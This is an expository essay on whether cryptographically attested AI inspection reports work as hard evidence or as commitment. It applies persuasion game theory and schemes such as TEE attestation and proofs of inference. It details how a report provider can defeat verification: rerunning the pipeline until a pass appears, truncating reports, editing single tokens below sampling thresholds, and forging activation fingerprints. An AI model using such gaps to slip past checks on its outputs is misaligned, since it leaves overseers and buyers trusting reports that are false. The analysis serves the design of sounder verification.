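# Attested AI Reports as Hard Evidence: When Full Disclosure Follows and When Withholding Defeats It

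## Three ways a report can be believed: cheap talk, hard evidence and commitment

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies how one party informs another when the two want different things. Theorists call the party with the information the sender and the party that acts on it the receiver. Examples include a prosecutor and a judge, a job applicant and an employer, and a seller and a buyer. The receiver knows that the sender hopes for a particular decision, and so has to ask whether the sender would have sent the same message even if it were false.

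AI systems now write some of the reports that pass between such parties, for example software inspections. An attested report is an AI output that comes with a proof, which the receiver can check, that a stated pipeline produced it. The pipeline is the fixed model, code and settings that turn an input into a report. The proof addresses the worry that the sender wrote or altered the report, but it does not obviously address the worry that the sender is withholding other reports. Economists studied this kind of selective disclosure decades before anyone attested an AI output, and they separate cases by what the sender can still do once it knows the facts.

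### A vendor, a buyer and a component

A software vendor offers a buyer a component that is either sound or flawed. This unknown fact is called the state of the world. Both sides know that 30 per cent of such components are sound, so the buyer's prior, meaning their belief before any report arrives, is a 0.3 probability that this one is sound.

The buyer earns 1 for adopting a sound component or rejecting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. If it believes the component is sound with probability p, adopting earns p on average and rejecting earns 1 − p, so it adopts when p is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2 it is indifferent, and by the usual convention it does what the sender prefers. The vendor earns 1 if the buyer adopts and 0 if not, whether the component is sound or flawed. With no report, the buyer's probability stays at 0.3, so it rejects the component.

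The numbers come from a well-known example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor always wants a conviction, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. The vendor corresponds to the prosecutor, "sound" to guilty, and "adopt" to convict.

A report matters to the buyer only by changing its belief, and Bayes's rule gives the size of the change. Take a test that passes every sound component and also passes half of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 components 300 are sound, and all of them pass. Of the 700 flawed ones 350 pass. A buyer who sees a pass is looking at one of 650 components, 300 of them sound:

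P(sound, given a pass) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The revised belief is called the posterior. After a pass it is above 0.3 but still too low for the buyer to accept. After a fail it is 0, because a sound component never fails this test.

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.65 × 0.46 + 0.35 × 0, or about 0.3, which is the prior. The average equals the prior for every test. If one result raises a rational buyer's belief, another must lower it, so the vendor cannot design a test that raises the belief on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of posteriors that averages back to the prior "Bayes plausible". They prove that Bayesian rationality imposes no other restriction, because every such spread can be produced by some test.

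### Cheap talk

Suppose first that the vendor, which knows the state, just tells the buyer about the component. This is cheap talk, because any sender can send the same message whatever the truth. The message has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and matters only if the receiver responds to it.

Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a worker, Sally, whose employer wants to put her in a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she wants what the employer wants, so she reports her ability truthfully and the employer believes her. If she instead wants the demanding job regardless of her ability because it pays more, she would claim high ability even if hers were low, so the employer learns nothing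 from her claim.

The vendor is in the same position as the second Sally, and nothing it says can change the buyer's decision. In an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its own conduct while the other keeps to its part, and the buyer's beliefs follow Bayes's rule. The vendor wants adoption whether its component is sound or flawed, so in both cases it sends only messages that bring the highest chance of adoption. The buyer's belief that the component is sound, averaged over these messages, is therefore still 0.3. After at least one of them the belief must be 0.3 or lower, and the buyer rejects. Since all these messages bring the same chance of adoption, that chance is zero.

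Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, state the same result for the court. With cheap talk, the only equilibrium outcome is that the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. Game theorists call this babbling, and every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium. The vendor's game is special because it has no better equilibrium.

The result depends on there being one component and one yes-or-no decision. In *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example with two goods in which a seller who cares only about making a sale can still be believed. The buyer can take at most one good, and the seller says which is better. The seller earns the same from either sale, so it has no reason to name the wrong one, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each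 other less, than the theory predicts, so a real buyer might well take the vendor's word even though, in theory, it would have no good reason to.

### Hard evidence

Hard evidence is a message that a sender can send only if it is true of them. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, model it in a way that goes back to the 1980s. The sender learns the state and then picks a message, which is a set of possible states that must include the true one. A vendor with a sound component can prove "sound" or send "sound or flawed", which is true but uninformative. A vendor with a flawed component can prove "flawed" or send the same uninformative message, but it cannot prove "sound".

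So the sender must tell the truth but can withhold part of it. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. Even if every figure on the chart is accurate, the buyer would still want to know about the models it omits.

In the vendor's case, if the component is sound, the vendor proves it and the buyer adopts. If the component is flawed, the vendor has nothing useful to show, and the buyer rejects it, knowing that the owner of a sound component would have shown the proof. The buyer therefore adopts exactly when the component is sound, which has probability 0.3. The vendor does better than the zero it gets from cheap talk, and the buyer also does better because it never makes a mistake.

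This is a generous assumption about evidence, because the vendor can prove exactly what the state is. Few inspections of real software could do that. With weaker evidence, the vendor still learns the facts first and then decides what to show.

### Commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow asked what happens if the sender gives up that decision. Before it knows anything about the particular component, the vendor chooses an experiment, which is a rule giving the probability of each signal in each state of the world. The buyer sees which experiment the vendor chose, the vendor runs it, and the buyer learns the result, whatever it is. Commitment means the sender binds itself in advance both to the experiment and to delivering its result.

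A vendor with this power could choose a perfect test, which would pass 30 per cent of components and leave it with the same 0.3 as hard evidence. It can do better with a test that passes every sound component and also passes each flawed one with probability q. After a pass, the buyer believes the component is sound with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q). The buyer adopts if that is at least 1/2, which requires 0.7q to be no more than 0.3, so q can be at most 3/7.

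Of the 1,000 components, all 300 sound ones pass, and so do 3/7 of the 700 flawed ones, which is another 300. Half of the 600 components that pass are sound, so a pass brings the buyer's belief that a component is sound to exactly 1/2, and it adopts. The chance of adoption is 0.6, twice what the vendor gets by proving the truth. The earlier test, with q at one half, passed slightly too many flawed components, so the buyer would not adopt even after a pass.

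No other test does better for the vendor. The buyer adopts only at beliefs of 1/2 or more, and its beliefs have to average 0.3, so it can hold a belief that high at most 60 per cent of the time. The buyer knows how the vendor built the test and why, and it still prefers to adopt after a pass, if only just. In the original example, the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants despite knowing that 70 per cent are innocent.

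The vendor captures the whole benefit. With no information, the buyer rejects everything and is right 70 per cent of the time. With the 3/7 test, it adopts 600 components, 300 of them flawed, and rejects 400 flawed ones, so it is still right 70 per cent of the time.

The extra 0.3 comes from randomness in the test. Kamenica and Lin point out that a prosecutor who can commit only to tests without randomness would choose full disclosure and get convictions 30 per cent of the time. With two states, a test without randomness reveals either the state or nothing. A vendor can get the effect of a random test without randomizing deliberately. An inspection of only part of the code catches some flawed components and misses others, which has the same effect as long as the buyer cannot tell in advance which flaws it will miss.

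Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. The commitment payoff, which is the most the sender can expect with commitment (0.6 here), is therefore an upper bound on the sender's expected payoff in all of these games.

### What the sender can still do once it knows

| | What the vendor can do after it learns the facts | Chance of adoption | Chance that the buyer decides rightly |
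|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Send any message | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hard evidence | Withhold or be vague, but not lie | 0.3 | 1 |
| Commitment | Nothing: the buyer gets the result of the chosen test | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Commitment is the most demanding of the three for the sender, as the 3/7 test shows. A vendor with a flawed component fails that test 4/7 of the time. If it could choose the result after learning the state, it would always choose a pass. The buyer would anticipate this, so a pass would leave its belief at 0.3 and adoption would fall back to zero. Titova and Zhang show that the prosecutor's 3/7 outcome also cannot be sustained when the sender has verifiable messages but no commitment. If one available message brings a conviction and another does not, a prosecutor facing an innocent defendant will always send the one that does, rather than sending it only 3/7 of the time.

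Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this degree of commitment is a strong assumption, but list settings where it seems a fair approximation. In *Brady v. Maryland* the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they fail to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and they would disclose unfavourable evidence anyway. Medical journals require researchers to register a randomised trial before enrolling anyone. A software maker that offers a limited trial version lets buyers see the results for themselves. In each case something outside the sender's control, such as a court, a registry or the buyer's own observation, prevents the sender from hiding a bad result.

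They also partly relax the assumption by letting the sender see the result privately and choose to conceal it, provided that whatever it does send is verifiable. The possible outcomes are the same. But the receiver still knows which experiment the sender chose, so the equivalence does not cover a buyer who does not know what tests the vendor ran.

Proof and commitment are separate, and a sender can have either, both or neither. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, build on this distinction with a single framework in which cheap talk, disclosure of evidence and Bayesian persuasion are all special cases. They predict that commitment has opposite effects on how much information gets through, depending on whether messages are verifiable. The vendor example fits this prediction. Commitment takes the buyer from no information to some if the vendor can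 only talk, but from full information to less if the vendor can prove the truth.

An attested AI report looks a little like hard evidence and a little like commitment. It resembles hard evidence because the vendor cannot make one up. It resembles commitment because the pipeline behind it is an experiment, a fixed procedure that yields each possible report with some probability, and a vendor could announce that pipeline in advance as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor announces an investigation. But the vendor may well read the report before the buyer does, and a sender who sees a certified result can still suppress it, as Azar (2026) observes in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*. Which of the three regimes does an attested AI report belong to?

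## What an attestation proves about one AI report, and what it leaves open

Suppose a vendor gives a buyer a report with the verdict "pass" and claims that a certified pipeline wrote it. The vendor could have run a cheaper or more lenient model, inspected a different component, or edited the text afterwards. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the vendor could have steered the random draws towards a pass. To rule all of this out, an attestation has to tie together the model and its code, the input, the randomness and the output.

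The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any size into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same fingerprint, so a signature on the fingerprint works as a signature on the file. A buyer who has the component can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation.

It also matters who signs. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that AI services could add to each answer, binding the customer's request to the output. Guan notes that this does not prove that the output is true, that the service added no hidden prompt, or that it used particular weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). If the signer is dishonest, the signature proves only that the signer signed. A vendor who runs the pipeline and signs its own reports could sign a "pass" that it typed itself, which would leave the buyer with cheap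 talk. Hard evidence has to come from something the vendor does not control, such as a chip with its own signing key or a mathematical proof of the computation.

### Signatures from the chip

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or change and even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a hash of the code running in the sealed area. A remote party can check this signature against the manufacturer's certificates.

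Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, run language models inside such an environment and chain three attestations together:

- model attestation = sign(hash(weights), nonce)
- input attestation = sign(hash(input), nonce)
- inference attestation = sign(hash(instructions, input attestation, model attestation, output), nonce)

The nonce is a fresh number that the checking party supplies, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The inference attestation contains the other two attestations, so changing the model, the input or a single word of the output invalidates it. The input can stay secret because only its hash leaves the sealed area. A vendor could therefore have its source code inspected without showing it to the buyer, but the buyer would need a published hash to compare with the attested one.

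In their system, a second model checks each output for private information, and a third rewrites the outputs that the second flags. Each step gets its own attestation, linked to the one before. An inspection pipeline with several steps would also need linked attestations, since the vendor could alter the text at an unattested step.

This evidence takes little time to produce. For models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, hashing the weights takes about a minute and happens only once, and the hardware attestations then add 0.02 to 0.18 per cent to the running time. Duddu and He also cite benchmarks that put the overhead of working inside the sealed area at under 7 per cent.

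### Proofs of the computation

In a cryptographic proof of inference, which does not rely on a chip, the prover writes the model's whole computation as a very large system of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The prover then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if the computation were false.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) constructs such a proof for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The proof establishes that the weights with a given public fingerprint produce exactly the given text from a given prompt and given randomness. Rounding in ordinary model arithmetic varies from run to run, so Solberg first replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and has one correct result at every step.

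The proof also covers where the text ends. Otherwise, the opening part of any valid output would also be valid, and a vendor could cut off an inspection report just before the paragraph that lists the flaws. According to Solberg, FlashProve, a proof system from the AI company Anthropic, has this gap, so a shortened reply passes as complete. In the hardware scheme, the hash of the whole output prevents later cuts.

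For a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens (the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time), one graphics processor makes the proof in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. In Solberg's measurements, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds. Each proof also reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so the method does not suit a company that keeps its model secret.

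*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's work despite the similar name, covers secret models. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and later proves that it holds a record of a computation consistent with them. To save work, the proof covers only random samples of that record. If half of the computation is bad, one sample misses the bad part with probability 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song allows for a provider that tries 2⁶⁴ times, whose chance of cheating successfully is then at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. There are three groups of 105 samples, or 315 in all.

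At the default settings, a provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass the check. This is sensible for catching a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model, since nearly every token is then bad, but it is poorly suited to an inspection report, where the verdict may be a single token. If a vendor running the pipeline changed "fail" to "pass" in a report of 1,000 tokens, 105 random draws would hit the changed token only about one time in ten, and the vendor could try again after a failure. Song acknowledges that the scheme is not guaranteed to catch such small changes. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would raise the number of samples to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6, and a one-word change would still fall below the threshold.

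Song's proofs also take a lot of computation. For a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, and with 153 samples instead of 315, one proof takes 450 seconds of graphics-processor time, though the proof itself is only 8 MiB. Other schemes need less computation but prove less. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.97 per cent to the prover's running time, but its guarantee against a wrong output is statistical and depends on which parts of the computation the checker picks. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues also note that their commitment checks do not establish where an output came from. All these time and size figures are the builders' own measurements.

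### Fixing the randomness in advance

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a weight, and a separate sampling rule picks one. Say the next token is the verdict, and the model gives "pass" a weight of 700 and "fail" a weight of 300. The rule draws a number from 0 to 999 and returns "pass" if the number is below 700 and "fail" otherwise. So the right model, run on the right component, can produce either verdict, and a vendor who could choose the draw would choose a number below 700.

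In Solberg's system, the random draws come from a number that the client supplies. The prover hashes this number together with the fingerprint of the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings to produce a seed. The draw at each position in the text is a hash of the seed and that position. The vendor cannot control the output of a hash, and the buyer can recompute the seed. Because the whole-number model has only one result at each step, once the client's number is fixed, it can produce only one report for that prompt and those settings.

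This binds the vendor only if the buyer supplies the number. In Solberg's setting, the client is a customer who sends a prompt to a company's server, and the server is the party under suspicion. A vendor that orders an inspection of its own component is itself the client, and could try different numbers until one produced a pass. The buyer should also settle the prompt in advance, since rewording it gives a new seed. Even then, as Solberg points out, a server can refuse to answer until it receives a number that gives a favorable result.

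A number supplied by the client does not always prevent the provider from sampling again. In Song's scheme, it prevents the provider from reusing an old response, but the randomness also depends on a number that the provider draws for each attempt, and the scheme does not stop the provider from drawing again. In the hardware scheme of Duddu and He, the nonce is signed but does not affect sampling. The signed values do not include a seed, and they left sampling on in their experiments so that repeated runs would differ. A vendor with such a system could use the same buyer-supplied nonce to produce several different reports on one component, all with valid attestations.

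Even when a model is set always to take the token with the highest weight, rounding differences can change its output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt with this setting produced 80 different texts. The paper finds that when a provider and a checker share a seed, and the checker runs the same model over the finished text, over 98 per cent of tokens match. That leaves the provider very little room to deviate from the model's output, but the checker needs the weights and the hardware to run them.

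The same paper explains why a proof has to cover the sampling. In some schemes, the provider sends fingerprints of the model's internal values, and the checker compares them with its own. But a provider could write any text it liked, run the genuine model over that text and send correct fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that such fingerprints show only that somebody can reconstruct the computation from the text, not that the model wrote it. A buyer relying on the fingerprints alone could not tell whether the pipeline produced a pass or the vendor typed it.

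### A genuine report can be wrong

Now suppose the attestation is perfect, so that the certified pipeline certainly wrote the report about this component. The pipeline itself errs 10 per cent of the time: it fails one in ten sound components and passes one in ten flawed ones. Out of 1,000 components, 300 are sound and 270 of them pass. Of the 700 flawed ones, 70 pass. The buyer who sees a pass therefore believes that the component is sound with probability

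270 / (270 + 70) ≈ 0.79

About one in five components that pass is flawed. This is higher than the 10 per cent error rate because most components are flawed to begin with. After a fail, the probability that the component is sound is 30 / 660, or about 0.05.

The attestation's proof of origin takes the buyer from rejecting to adopting, because without it a "pass" would be cheap talk and the buyer's belief would stay at 0.3. Song's target for the chance of a false proof is already 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, and lowering it further would leave the buyer's belief after a "pass" at 0.79. A pipeline that erred 1 per cent of the time would raise that belief to about 0.98.

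The buyer has to learn the error rate from another source, for instance from tests on components whose condition is already known. Those tests have to use the same version of the pipeline that the attestation names, because an error rate measured on the original model may not hold for the version used in the proof. Solberg's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model gives the same most likely next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text collection, although for two related models the whole-number and original versions score within 2 percentage points of each other on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

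An attestation can be valid even when the certified code has a bug. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and led its model to put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. If the certified code had contained that bug, every attestation would still have checked out. And if the vendor chooses the input, even an accurate report covers only what the vendor submitted, which might be a cleaned-up copy of its code or only the best-written third.

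### Reports as types and messages

All this can be put in the terms of hard evidence, on the assumption that the chip or the proof system is sound.

The sender's type is the set of attested reports it holds. It may know other things, for example that its engineers found a serious flaw last week, but it cannot prove them. Its message can be any subset of its reports, including the empty one, so a vendor with three reports has eight possible messages. Each report it shows is hard evidence that it holds that report, since a vendor without the report could not show it.

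Suppose a vendor can run the pipeline twice on one component, and one run would give a pass and the other a fail. The vendor may hold either report, both or neither. A message's certifiable set is the set of vendor types that could have sent it.

| What the vendor shows | Who could have shown it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any vendor |
| The pass | A vendor with only the pass, or with both reports |
| The fail | A vendor with only the fail, or with both reports |
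| Both | Only a vendor with both reports |

Showing some reports proves that the vendor holds at least those, so a vendor can pretend to hold fewer reports than it does but not more. A vendor that holds only the pass cannot prove that it holds nothing else, because a vendor that also holds a fail can show the buyer the same pass. The sender in Titova and Zhang's model, by contrast, can prove the exact state.

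The details of the attestation determine which reports the vendor can present. If the proof covers the whole text, the vendor must show all of a report or none of it, so it cannot make a mixed report look good by leaving out a paragraph. If the buyer accepts only reports that carry its own nonce, the vendor cannot use older ones. If the nonce also fixes the randomness, and the buyer chooses the prompt and the input, only one report can answer the request, whereas the hardware scheme could allow many.

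So a genuine pass does not certify that the component is sound, that the pipeline ran only once, or that the vendor holds no other reports. The attestation of a fifth run looks just like that of a first. (Whether a log or a counter could change this is a separate question.) The last two claims are distinct, because a vendor that ran the pipeline five times and deleted the four failed reports now holds only the pass. The vendor can add that it ran the pipeline once and is showing everything, but that statement is cheap talk because the attestation does not cover it.

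## Why an attested report is not a commitment to report

The vendor's claim that it ran the pipeline once and is showing everything is cheap talk, but Bayesian persuasion assumes such a claim is true. In the standard model, as Kamenica (2019) describes it in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the sender's only move is to choose the experiment. It cannot then withhold the result or ask for another.

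A vendor with attested reports still has a move at that point. The argument that attestation falls short of commitment has three premises:

1. In the standard model, the sender earns the commitment payoff because the receiver knows the experiment and gets its result, whatever it is.
2. An attestation proves which pipeline produced a report, so the receiver knows the experiment behind every report it sees.
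3. The sender can read a report before deciding whether to send it, and if it keeps the report back, the receiver does not see the attestation either.

Attestation guarantees that the receiver knows which experiment produced any report that arrives, but it does not guarantee that the sender will deliver the report. The sender therefore has evidence without commitment. In some games, such a sender can still get the commitment payoff in equilibrium, but that depends on the game and the receiver's beliefs, neither of which attestation determines.

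*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) splits the commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver knows what information the sender gathered, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender cannot fabricate or misreport it. Attestation rules out fabrication but does nothing to ensure full disclosure. It meets the first condition only in part, because the buyer learns about just the runs that the vendor shows.

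The missing reports affect the meaning of the ones that arrive. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that in their model, the sender's choice of experiment determines what each message means. If the vendor chooses which reports to send, the meaning of a "pass" also depends on what the buyer thinks the vendor does with its fails.

"Commitment" also has a separate meaning in cryptography, which can make attestation look stronger than it is. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a cryptographic commitment scheme as a two-phase protocol in which the sender first fixes a value without revealing it, then later reveals it and proves it is the same value. A vendor could commit to a report in this sense by publishing a scrambled version that only the vendor can unlock. The vendor could not change the report afterwards, but could decline to unlock it. Commitment in the economic sense also requires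 the sender to deliver the result.

### What redrawing does to a pass

Suppose the certified pipeline is the 3/7 test, which passes every sound component and 3/7 of the flawed ones. The attestations are perfect, each run uses fresh randomness, and the vendor reads each report before deciding whether to send it.

If both sides know that the vendor can run the pipeline only once, the vendor gains nothing by reading the result before deciding whether to disclose it. The vendor will show a pass and hide a fail, but the buyer can infer a fail from silence, so the chance of adoption is still 0.6.

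Now let the vendor run the pipeline as often as it likes, for free and out of the buyer's sight. A sound component passes the first time. A flawed one fails 4/7 of the time, but the vendor can delete the fail and run the pipeline again until it gets a pass. Every vendor ends up with a valid attested pass, so the buyer's belief after seeing one is

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

Although every attestation is genuine, the buyer learns nothing from them and rejects the component. The chance of adoption falls to 0, as it would with cheap talk.

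More accurate pipelines have the same problem. A pass from a single run of the pipeline with a 10 per cent error rate raised the buyer's belief to 0.79. But that pipeline passes a flawed component one time in ten, so a vendor who keeps rerunning it can always get a pass, and the buyer's belief goes back to 0.3. When the vendor can rerun a test without limit, a pass is informative only if no flawed component can ever pass. If such a test also passes every sound component, the vendor gets adoption 30 per cent of the time, which is the payoff from hard evidence in the original example.

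### Azar's stress tests

Azar, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studies the same problem in bank stress tests, where a regulator assesses how well banks would withstand a crisis. The regulator is the sender, the depositors are the receivers, and the state is a bank's balance sheet. Weak banks face no market pressure if the regulator reveals nothing, but if it reveals everything, depositors may rush to withdraw because each expects the others to do so. Azar therefore considers a random rule that separates weak banks from strong ones often enough to discipline the weak banks, but groups them together often enough to prevent panic.

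A regulator who publishes the rule in advance may still prefer a better result than the one the rule produces after seeing the balance sheet. A certificate can prove that each published result came from the announced rule, but a regulator who sees each result before publishing it can still suppress the unfavorable ones. Depositors then see a selection of results instead of the distribution the regulator promised. Azar calls this kind of selection "grinding".

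His solution is to keep the result from the sender. He calls the mechanism Receiver-Private Certified Bayesian Persuasion, and it has three steps:

1. The mechanism draws the state and tells the sender what it is.
2. It draws a result according to the announced rule and gives it to the receiver.
3. The sender learns nothing about the result, beyond what the state and the rule already imply.

In the banking application, the bank makes a cryptographic commitment to its balance-sheet figures, and an auditor or regulator confirms their accuracy. A joint computation then applies the rule and sends depositors the result, with a certificate that the rule produced it. The result can also go to a public bulletin board, but it must not go through the regulator first. Azar cites two pieces of evidence that such a system is becoming practical, the GENIUS Act (a July 2025 US law on dollar-backed digital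 currencies) and the growth of financial claims that exist as auditable digital records.

The vendor could do something similar with a sealed chip that encrypts each report so that only the buyer can read it. The vendor then forwards the report without knowing what it says. With the 3/7 test, the chance of adoption is again 0.6, and extra runs no longer help the vendor. If it runs the pipeline ten times on a flawed component and forwards one of the ten encrypted reports, it can't tell which ones are passes, so the chance that it forwards a pass is still 3/7.

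Azar's privacy condition covers everything the sender can observe while the protocol runs. For example, if failing reports were usually longer than passing ones, the vendor could guess the verdict from the length of the encrypted file, and the mechanism would not meet the condition.

### Refusing before the draw and refusing after it

Azar acknowledges that cryptography cannot force an unwilling party to take part, so he defines a second version of the mechanism in which the sender may refuse after learning the state. If the sender refuses, the receiver gets a public notice of the refusal. Otherwise, the mechanism draws the result and gives it to the receiver. Because the draw happens after the sender decides, refusal can depend on the state but not on the result.

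In the vendor's case, this kind of refusal does no harm. A vendor with a sound component is certain to pass if it continues. A vendor with a flawed one has a 3/7 chance of passing if it continues and none if it refuses, provided the buyer rejects after a refusal. Both kinds of vendor therefore continue, and adoption stays at 0.6. The vendor could throw away each fail and start again because its refusal could depend on the result.

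Azar's payoff guarantee is narrower than this. He proves that if both sides follow the protocol, their expected payoffs are almost exactly those of the commitment model. In the version where the sender can refuse, this holds given that the sender continues, and he does not show that every sender would want to. A regulator might refuse for a weak bank if depositors would otherwise leave their money where it is. The public refusal could then reveal the weakness that the random rule was meant to obscure.

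Hiding the result also does little if the sender can predict it. If the rule has no randomness, a sender who knows the state also knows the result. For example, if an AI pipeline always writes the same report about the same code, the vendor could run its own copy beforehand, see a fail, and refuse to take part in the official run. If the pipeline draws fresh randomness each time, running a copy shows the vendor only how likely each result is.

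Alternatively, both sides could learn the result at the same time. Cryptographers call a joint computation fair if neither party can take its own output and leave the other with nothing. Pass, Shi and Tramer (2016), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, show that fairness is possible if both parties have chips that attest to their own computations and the chips have trusted clocks. If only one party, such as the vendor, has a chip, fairness is impossible for computations in general, even with a trusted clock. Azar's mechanism avoids the problem by giving the sender no result.

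### Why the mechanism needs secure two-party computation

Secure two-party computation allows two parties to compute something from their private inputs so that each learns only the output meant for it. Azar's main theorem is that anyone who can build his mechanism can build secure two-party computation, and vice versa. The proof uses a simpler tool called random oblivious transfer, which gives the sender two random strings, numbered 0 and 1. It gives the receiver one of them, chosen by a fair coin, along with its number. The sender does not learn which string the receiver has, and the receiver learns nothing about the other string.

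Azar gets random oblivious transfer from persuasion by treating the transfer as a persuasion problem. The state is a pair of random strings, which the sender knows. The rule is to toss a fair coin to choose one of the strings and show it to the receiver. The mechanism hides the result from the sender, so the sender does not know which string the receiver saw. It shows the receiver only the result, so the other string stays secret. Running the mechanism once with this rule is exactly one random oblivious transfer.

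The opposite direction takes more steps. The sender now has two messages, and the receiver wants to read one of them without revealing which. Each random string can serve as a pad, a secret that completely hides a message when combined with it. Suppose the receiver holds pad 0 and wants message 1. It asks the sender to swap the order, so the sender hides message 1 with pad 0 and message 0 with pad 1. The receiver can then read message 1 but not message 0. If it had wanted message 0, it would have asked the sender to keep the order. Because the sender doesn't know which pad the receiver has, it can't tell from the request which message the receiver wants.

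Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, and Kilian, showed in the 1980s that this kind of private choice is enough to build any secure two-party computation. The persuasion mechanism is such a computation. It draws a state, reveals it to the sender, waits for the sender to continue or refuse, then draws a result and reveals it to the receiver. The two parties can therefore carry it out without a trusted intermediary.

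The theorem makes the mechanism feasible in principle, because oblivious transfer follows from standard assumptions behind public-key cryptography, including some that researchers expect to hold against quantum computers. It gives little indication of how much computation the mechanism would need. Azar requires only that a computer can apply the rule in polynomial time, and running a language model with billions of parameters meets that requirement. A joint computation would have to cover the whole model, and he neither builds such a system nor estimates its running time.

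Azar also concludes that the result must be hidden from the sender whenever the sender must be unable to change what reaches the receiver, but this is too strong if the goal is only the commitment payoff. The vendor with a single run got the full 0.6 even though it read its report first. Kamenica and Gentzkow's finding on verifiable messages likewise lets the sender see the experiment's result, as long as the receiver knows which experiment the sender chose. A limit on the number of runs that both sides know about can therefore partly replace secrecy. The theorem establishes what cryptography is needed for a mechanism in which the sender learns nothing about the result.

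### Someone else has to vouch for the state

In Azar's model, the mechanism draws the state itself and keeps an authenticated copy, so the result is always about the true state. In the banking application, audits and supervisors do this job, and Azar says that the cryptography does not replace them. If a bank hides its losses from the auditor, the mechanism will correctly apply the rule to false figures.

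A software vendor writes the component and submits it for inspection. If it submits a cleaned-up copy, the buyer will privately receive an accurate result about that copy instead of the actual component.

Azar's paper is a New York Fed staff report circulated for comment. Its findings are preliminary, and its views are his own, not necessarily the bank's. But the suppression problem does not depend on the theorem. It arises because the sender sees the result before deciding what to do with it.

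### Does certifying the pipeline already fix the experiment?

Since a certified pipeline is itself an experiment, it may seem that the vendor commits to one as soon as it names its pipeline.

But the buyer learns from the reports that arrive, which depend on both the pipeline and the vendor's choices. Each draw from the pipeline passes a flawed component with probability 3/7, but a vendor with unlimited redraws can keep drawing until the component passes, so the buyer always sees a pass. The buyer therefore faces an experiment that passes everything and carries no information.

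The objection is more serious if the vendor also has to publish the first result. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who publicly commits to an initial experiment whose result both sides see. The sender can then run more experiments in private, up to a limit only it knows, and show whichever results it likes.

By their criterion, the vendor keeps its 0.6 under these rules. After a pass, the buyer already adopts, so the vendor gains nothing from more evidence. A fail proves that the component is flawed, and no later report can change that. But this holds only if the buyer sees the first result whether it is a pass or a fail, and an attestation does not guarantee that.

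If the buyer has more options, even a public first result may not be enough. Dai and colleagues give an example with three possible actions, which can be recast as rejecting a component (worth 0 to the vendor), using it on a small scale (worth 2) and adopting it fully (worth 3). The buyer chooses small-scale use once its belief that the component is sound reaches 1/3, and full adoption once its belief passes 2/3. With a prior of 0.3, the vendor's best committed test passes every sound component and 6/7 of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 components, 900 pass and 300 of those are sound, so a pass raises the buyer's belief to exactly 1/3. The vendor's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

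After a pass, a vendor that can run a second, perfectly accurate test in private has a reason to do so. If the component is sound, the vendor shows the proof and gets 3 instead of 2. If it is flawed, the vendor hides the result and hopes to keep the 2. A buyer that suspects this treats the absence of a second report as a bad sign, so its belief that the component is sound drops below 1/3 and it rejects the component. The vendor would therefore like to prove that it ran no second test.

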